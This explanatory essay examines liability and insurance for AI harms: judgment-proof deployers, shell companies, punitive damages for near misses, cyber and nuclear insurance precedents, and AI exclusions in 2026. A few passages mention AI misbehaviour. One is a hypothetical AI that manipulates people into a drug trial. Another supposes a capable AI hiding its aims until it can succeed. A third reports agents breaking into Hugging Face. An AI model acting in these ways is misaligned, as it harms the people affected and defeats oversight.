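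Companies can also sell an asset before the liability attached to it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells that change hands are then less likely to be plugged. An AI company could likewise sell an ageing agent to a buyer with few assets, so a law on financial guarantees would have to cover the buyer too.

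### Small deployers of a rich developer's model

Many AI deployers are likely to be judgment-proof, because a small team can rent access to a powerful model and build a product on it for very little money. Suppose a deployer with $2 million sells hospitals an agent that updates patient records. The agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. Having staff review risky changes would cost $300,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5 percent, preventing $750,000 of expected harm.

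The deployer expects to lose only $40,000 a year without the reviews, so it doesn't pay for them. It wouldn't pay for them under a negligence rule either, even if every court considered the reviews a basic precaution.

If the developer must pay whatever the deployer can't, its expected damages are $960,000 a year without the reviews and $240,000 with them. It would gain by requiring the reviews as a condition of access, or even by paying for them. Shifting liability to the developer therefore improves safety in this example, but it wouldn't be expected to if the deployer could pay.

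The developer needs a way to check that the reviews take place. Without one, it may refuse to serve small medical companies, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers after Vitek went bankrupt. Asking small deployers for a deposit or proof of insurance would do less damage than refusing to serve them, though some couldn't afford it.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says a victim could sue the developer, a company that adapted the model and the deployer together. He says most states have joint and several liability, so the developer in the hospital example could have to pay the whole $50 million. In the other states, the developer would pay only its own share, and the victim would not recover any part of the deployer's share above $2 million.

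In any state, the developer pays only if it is itself liable. Under negligence, it could argue that it supplied a sound model and that the missing reviews were the deployer's fault. The European directive's defence for component makers could also protect it. Strict liability for the developer's own activity would remove this defence, so it would help victims most when the deployer is poor.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why a second defendant matters. The families who had settled with the company nine months earlier had also sued Google, which could pay.

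### Shells and minimum assets

A rich developer could sell risky services through a deployer that it owns but gives few assets. American courts can pierce the corporate veil and hold the owner liable, but a subsidiary's lack of assets is often not enough. Courts usually want evidence that the owner abused the separation, for example by mixing the two companies' money or emptying the subsidiary to cheat its creditors.

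This arrangement protects AI developers less than it protects chemical companies. If the parent trained the model, victims can sue it for its own carelessness or defective product without piercing the corporate veil. To avoid this liability, the parent would have to move the training into the subsidiary as well, and the subsidiary would then ordinarily own the model, which is the group's most valuable asset. Easier veil-piercing would help victims most when the parent's only role is to own a careless deployer. It would not help victims of an independent start-up, which has no rich owner to sue.

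Legislators can instead require every company that offers a risky product to have a minimum level of assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this may lead companies to make better decisions about risk but may also exclude some whose activities are worthwhile. Suppose the hospital deployer carries out the reviews and its product brings $3 million a year in benefits after costs, against $250,000 of expected harm. A law requiring $50 million in assets would close the business even though its benefits far exceed the expected harm.

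Compulsory insurance might let the deployer stay, because it would pay a premium instead of finding $50 million. The deployer would rarely buy that much cover voluntarily, because with $2 million to lose and $50 million of possible harm, 96 percent of a fair premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims. But Shavell warns that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe precautions, so the deployer might stop the reviews once it is insured.

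### Charging for near misses

None of these remedies is enough if the harm exceeds what the developer, its owners and its insurers can pay together. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a dangerous drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Whoever released the system couldn't have ruled out misbehavior on a larger scale, and the damages would reflect that risk.

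Suppose developers can expect 100 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe. Charging $2 billion for each near miss makes them pay, on average, for the whole risk. If the safety regimes in Ramakrishnan's example reduce near misses and catastrophes in the same proportion, expected punitive damages are $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer with $5 billion now chooses the comprehensive regime.

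The method fails if near misses are too rare. With only five near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $40 billion, but the developer could pay at most $5 billion, so it would stop at the advanced regime. Weil says punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but that ten are unlikely to be enough for the most extreme risks. An AI system capable enough to hide its aims until it could succeed might give no warning. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

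American law is another obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with ordinary damages. Weil told AXRP that judges are unlikely to change this on their own. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional question would remain.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, even though experts disagree wildly about it. Weil replies that inaccurate individual awards are acceptable as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. That is a reasonable answer for a company that faces many awards, but it is less reassuring for a developer with $5 billion, which one excessive award could bankrupt.

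Weil also worries that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without fixing the underlying danger. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide these accidents. An accident that injures a few people might normally cost $10 million, but it would cost $2.01 billion once a court recognized it as a near miss. The proposal could therefore make developers less open unless the law also penalized concealment heavily.

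### When a lab has little left to lose

Large awards can also encourage a lab to take more risk if they leave it almost bankrupt. Suppose a lab has $2 billion and owes $1.9 billion in damages from earlier accidents. If it releases its next model carefully, it will earn $200 million, which would leave its owners with $300 million. If it rushes the release, it has an even chance of earning $1 billion, which would leave them with $1.1 billion, or causing an accident that adds $3 billion in damages, which would leave them with nothing.

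If the rushed release succeeds, the owners have $1.1 billion, and if it fails they have nothing, so they average $550 million. They do better with the rushed release than the careful one, even though it loses $1 billion on average when everyone's losses are counted. The lab could have paid the earlier victims in full, but after a second accident all the victims would share $2 billion and receive about 41 cents for each dollar they were owed. A lab with $10 billion and no debts would choose the careful release.

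Negligence doesn't remove this temptation, since the owners gain from rushing even if a court is certain to call it careless. But strict liability can put more labs in this position. A careful but unlucky lab may owe $1.9 billion under strict liability and nothing under an accurate negligence rule.

Research is divided on whether struggling companies take more risk. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found they do and several that did not. Such companies may avoid risk because managers want to protect their jobs, and lenders often restrict what a weak borrower can do. Akey and Appel's own results suggest a simpler explanation for some of the harm, which is that companies short of cash stop spending on pollution control to pay more urgent bills. A struggling AI lab might cut its safety team for the same reason.

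Regulators could check a lab's finances as well as its safety tests before each major release. If the lab also had to renew a financial guarantee each time, the guarantor would have its own money at stake and could refuse to back a rushed release.

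## Insurance

A liability insurer may have some of a regulator's power, as does a guarantor that can refuse to back a rushed release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90 percent of all payments to tort victims. If strict liability makes AI companies pay for more accidents, insurers will influence how much the rule costs those companies and which precautions reduce that cost.

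Suppose a company with $150 million sells an agent that earns $2 million a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected damages are $1 million a year, so the agent is worth selling. The owners may still withdraw it to avoid a 1 percent chance each year of losing most of the company. An insurer that covers many unrelated risks can take on this one for, say, $1.2 million a year. The company can then keep selling the agent and earn a steady $800,000 a year.

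Insurance can therefore prevent strict liability from driving out useful products merely because their makers are cautious, but not if the premium is too high. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers charge extra when they are unsure how large a risk is. At a premium of $2.5 million, the company would lose money on an agent whose benefits exceed its expected harm.

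### When a premium rewards care

Suppose a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Expected damages would fall from $1 million to $400,000. The table leaves out the insurer's own costs, except for a $50,000 audit that the company pays for.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
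| No insurance | $1 million | $600,000 | Installs it |
| Flat premium of $1 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | Leaves it out |
| Premium falls to $400,000 after an audit | $1 million | $650,000 | Installs it |

The flat premium creates moral hazard, because the company pays for the safeguard and the insurer keeps the savings. An insurer that can't check for the safeguard can reduce the problem by making its customer bear part of each loss. In this example, the company installs the safeguard if it has to bear more than a third of any damages.

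Adverse selection occurs when an insurer can't tell safe customers from risky ones and attracts mainly the risky ones. Suppose half of all deployers are each expected to cause $20,000 of harm a year and the other half $100,000. An insurer that charges everyone the average, $60,000, loses the careful deployers, who would pay perhaps $30,000 at most. It must then charge the rest $100,000, and the careful ones go without cover. Compulsory insurance would keep them insured, but they would be paying for other companies' carelessness.

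AI companies seem to differ in this way. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards.

### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, since both must work out how much harm an activity causes and which precautions are worthwhile. Insurers can inspect their customers, and can charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. In Trout's summary of the argument, insurers have a reason to do this because they keep the savings from any accident they prevent after selling a policy.

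Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to copy successful examples such as the Closed Claims Project, an American study of old malpractice cases. Insurers gave anaesthetists discounts of 15 to 25 percent for adopting its recommendations. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better drugs and equipment probably account for part of the decline.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, the doubters point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or that saved money by helping customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. One study found that insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid discrimination suits. Another difficulty is that an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors.

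The liability rule affects how an insurer saves money. If a developer must pay for any harm it causes, precautions that only make it look careful lose most of their value, so the insurer gains more by preventing injuries. Trout therefore thinks clear and strict liability suits regulation by insurers. But even under strict liability, an insurer can save money by disputing what caused the harm.

### What cyber insurers learned too late

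Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures, is the closest precedent for AI insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little to make companies safer. Insurers lacked data from the start. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which victims usually kept quiet to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Early policies therefore covered mainly data breaches.

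Insurers built up their own records as they covered more kinds of attack, but attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers received far more claims than they expected for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

They also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, which missed important technical details. For example, a company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had set up the encryption badly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, which is close to the flat premium in the table. A company that improved its security often got no discount.

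Better assessments were possible, but brokers and customers wanted quick ones, and an insurer that demanded more risked losing business. Lawyers controlled investigations, which also made it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards worked.

Trout and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but think the better insurers did reduce losses. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quartile consistently paid out a much smaller share of premiums in claims than the rest. The gap in this share between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. In a German survey, cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy.

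This is better evidence that some insurers can recognise risky customers than that they make customers safer. An insurer can keep its claims low by turning risky companies away, which leaves those companies as vulnerable as before. The German businesses that bought insurance may also have been more careful to begin with. Insurers that reimburse ransoms may make extortion more profitable, but this effect should be weaker for AI accidents in which nobody is attacking the system.

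### Whether AI insurers can see the risk

An AI insurer can test the product it covers. Trout and colleagues propose putting each agent through realistic tasks and simulated attacks, then basing the premium on how often it fails, how badly, and how much the customer uses it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout and sells such insurance, already requires customers to meet its own safety standard, with new tests every quarter. AIUC would profit if the industry adopted this approach, but testing does address the main weakness of questionnaires.

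Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to lack the necessary experts and to face the same pressure for quick assessments. They also see little agreement about which AI safeguards work. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because developers restrict access to the most capable models. Tests are likely to be more useful for pricing frequent mistakes, such as wrong refunds, than for pricing rare disasters.

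Some states want independent organisations to check AI systems. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that allows it to license up to five verifiers in a pilot starting in July 2027. A company whose system passes could use the result as evidence in a lawsuit. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and that an insurer relying on their work would have its own money at stake. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS report.

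### Open to insurers, but not to everyone

Trout and colleagues want insurers to require logs of what an AI agent receives, produces and does, because without them an insurer handling a claim has little except its customer's own account. A company might prefer to keep no logs because they could help victims prove causation, but it may have to keep them to get insurance.

An insurer that pays the damages shares its customer's interest in keeping those logs from the victim. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. Insurance therefore makes developers more open with insurers, and helps victims mainly by ensuring that a log exists for a court to demand. Outsiders without a court order have much less power to obtain one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what they had done.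 As of August 2026, OpenAI had not agreed, according to CSIS.

Insurers don't readily share information with one another either. American law lets them pool data on claims, but each hopes its own data will give it an advantage. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing partnership until 2021, more than 20 years after the first policies. Trout and colleagues therefore want governments to require companies to report serious AI incidents.

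### The market in 2026

Many businesses are insured against AI accidents even though their insurers never meant to cover such accidents. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Whether such a policy pays can depend on its wording. For example, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent.

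Insurers are now removing this accidental cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them an exclusion for generative AI since January 2026, and in July it was drafting more for AI agents. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

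An insurer with approval for an exclusion may not be using it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. But some exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

Companies can buy specialist policies instead, but their limits are low. CSIS lists limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla AI and $50 million from AIUC. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while facing claims worth billions. If OpenAI caused the $200 billion accident in Ramakrishnan's example, this insurance would cover at most 0.15 percent of it. Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

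OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. A captive can set money aside for future claims, but the losses stay within the corporate group, and no outside insurer stands to lose money by misjudging the risk.

These exclusions spread in the United States without a general strict liability rule for AI, so such a rule can't have caused them. CSIS points to a rapid rise in lawsuits, a lack of data on losses and the danger that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments.

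Strict liability would increase the number of claims insurers have to pay, which could lead more of them to withdraw. But it would also remove one source of uncertainty, because under negligence a single court ruling about what counts as reasonable care can make many customers liable for practices their insurers had considered safe.

The shortage of cover may be temporary. In May 2026 Abraham and another insurance law scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued that fears about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and many small companies could not wait that long.

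### What an exclusion does to a small deployer

A small deployer usually can't pass the risk back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with $1 million in assets uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. The agent adds $100,000 a year to the firm's profits but has a 1 percent chance each year of sending $5 million to the wrong accounts. Insurance costs $60,000 a year. A more limited agent, which only prepares payments for a person to approve, adds $20,000 a year and carries almost no risk.

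| Firm's choice | Average yearly gain to the firm | Expected loss left to clients |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent, insured | $40,000 | 0 |
| Full agent, uninsured | $90,000, with a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy | $40,000 |
| Limited agent | $20,000 | 0 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 |

If the firm's insurer excludes AI and the firm can't find another policy, it loses the first option. An owner with little to lose may use the full agent uninsured, leaving clients to bear most of any large loss. A more cautious owner, or one whose clients insist on proof of insurance, will buy the limited agent. If the exclusion also covers that agent, the owner may stop using AI altogether.

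A lack of insurance can therefore reduce demand for capable systems even when their benefits exceed the harm they cause. It affects careful and careless deployers alike, whereas the Texas bond requirement mainly drove out drillers with poor safety records.

### What the nuclear industry's scheme would offer AI

When private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power on their own, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now combines compulsory insurance with a limit on what the industry has to pay:

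| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First | About $500 million | Private insurers, in return for premiums |
| Second | About $13 billion | All reactor operators, after an accident |
| Above these | No fixed amount | The government, if Congress approves further compensation |

Some other countries have a similar arrangement under the Paris Convention. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million from the member states together.

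Nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers to inspect the plants they cover, and Trout and colleagues write that a plant's safety report can change its premium by up to about 40 percent. Insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor operates, which a later study found to be roughly right. A government report from the same period had put the chance at 1 in 20,000.

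The closest supervision, however, came after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when nuclear operators realised how much damage to their own plants their insurance would not cover. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. An insurer that the operators own requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute told the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

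The act's second layer had existed since 1975 without leading operators to supervise one another in this way, perhaps because they pay for it only after an accident. Federal regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the improvement in safety wasn't due to insurance alone.

The limit on what operators pay is a subsidy. If an accident caused $100 billion of harm, the first two layers would provide $13.5 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $86.5 billion. Operators pay nothing for that part of the risk, so nuclear power costs them less than it would under full strict liability.

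Victims still do better than they would by suing a single utility with $5 billion, but the utility has less to lose. With about a hundred reactors sharing the second layer, it would owe roughly $130 million for each reactor it owns, though it would also lose the damaged plant. Trout and colleagues point out that the scheme has made a modest profit for the government. That profit is weak evidence of the subsidy's size, because no American accident has been costly enough to exhaust the industry's layers.

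Trout proposes a similar scheme for AI catastrophes. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to buy insurance. He thinks raising the limit far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity. But less activity may be the right result if a model's expected harm exceeds its benefits.

A limit on AI developers' liability would have to come with a large industry fund. Kierans and colleagues describe the nuclear liability limit as the most insurance available to the nuclear industry. If the law limited an AI developer's liability to the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly has, the developer would escape nearly all the cost of a catastrophe. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

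Such a fund might give AI developers stronger incentives than nuclear operators have, because it would have fewer members. If five developers shared a $20 billion fund equally, an accident would cost each of them $4 billion, so they would have good reason to watch one another. Trout would go further and require developers to insure against catastrophes from the start, preferably through an insurer they own together. He would not let each developer use its own captive insurer instead.

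Other parts of the scheme fit AI less well. Trout would let victims sue only the developer, just as victims of a nuclear accident can sue only the plant's operator. This would simplify lawsuits, but careless deployers would have little reason to improve unless the developer could recover some of the damages from them.

Deciding when the government should pay would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear accident happens at a known site under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses over several months. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they settled only in January 2024. A law that promised public money after an AI catastrophe would need to define "catastrophe" clearly enough to avoid a similar delay.
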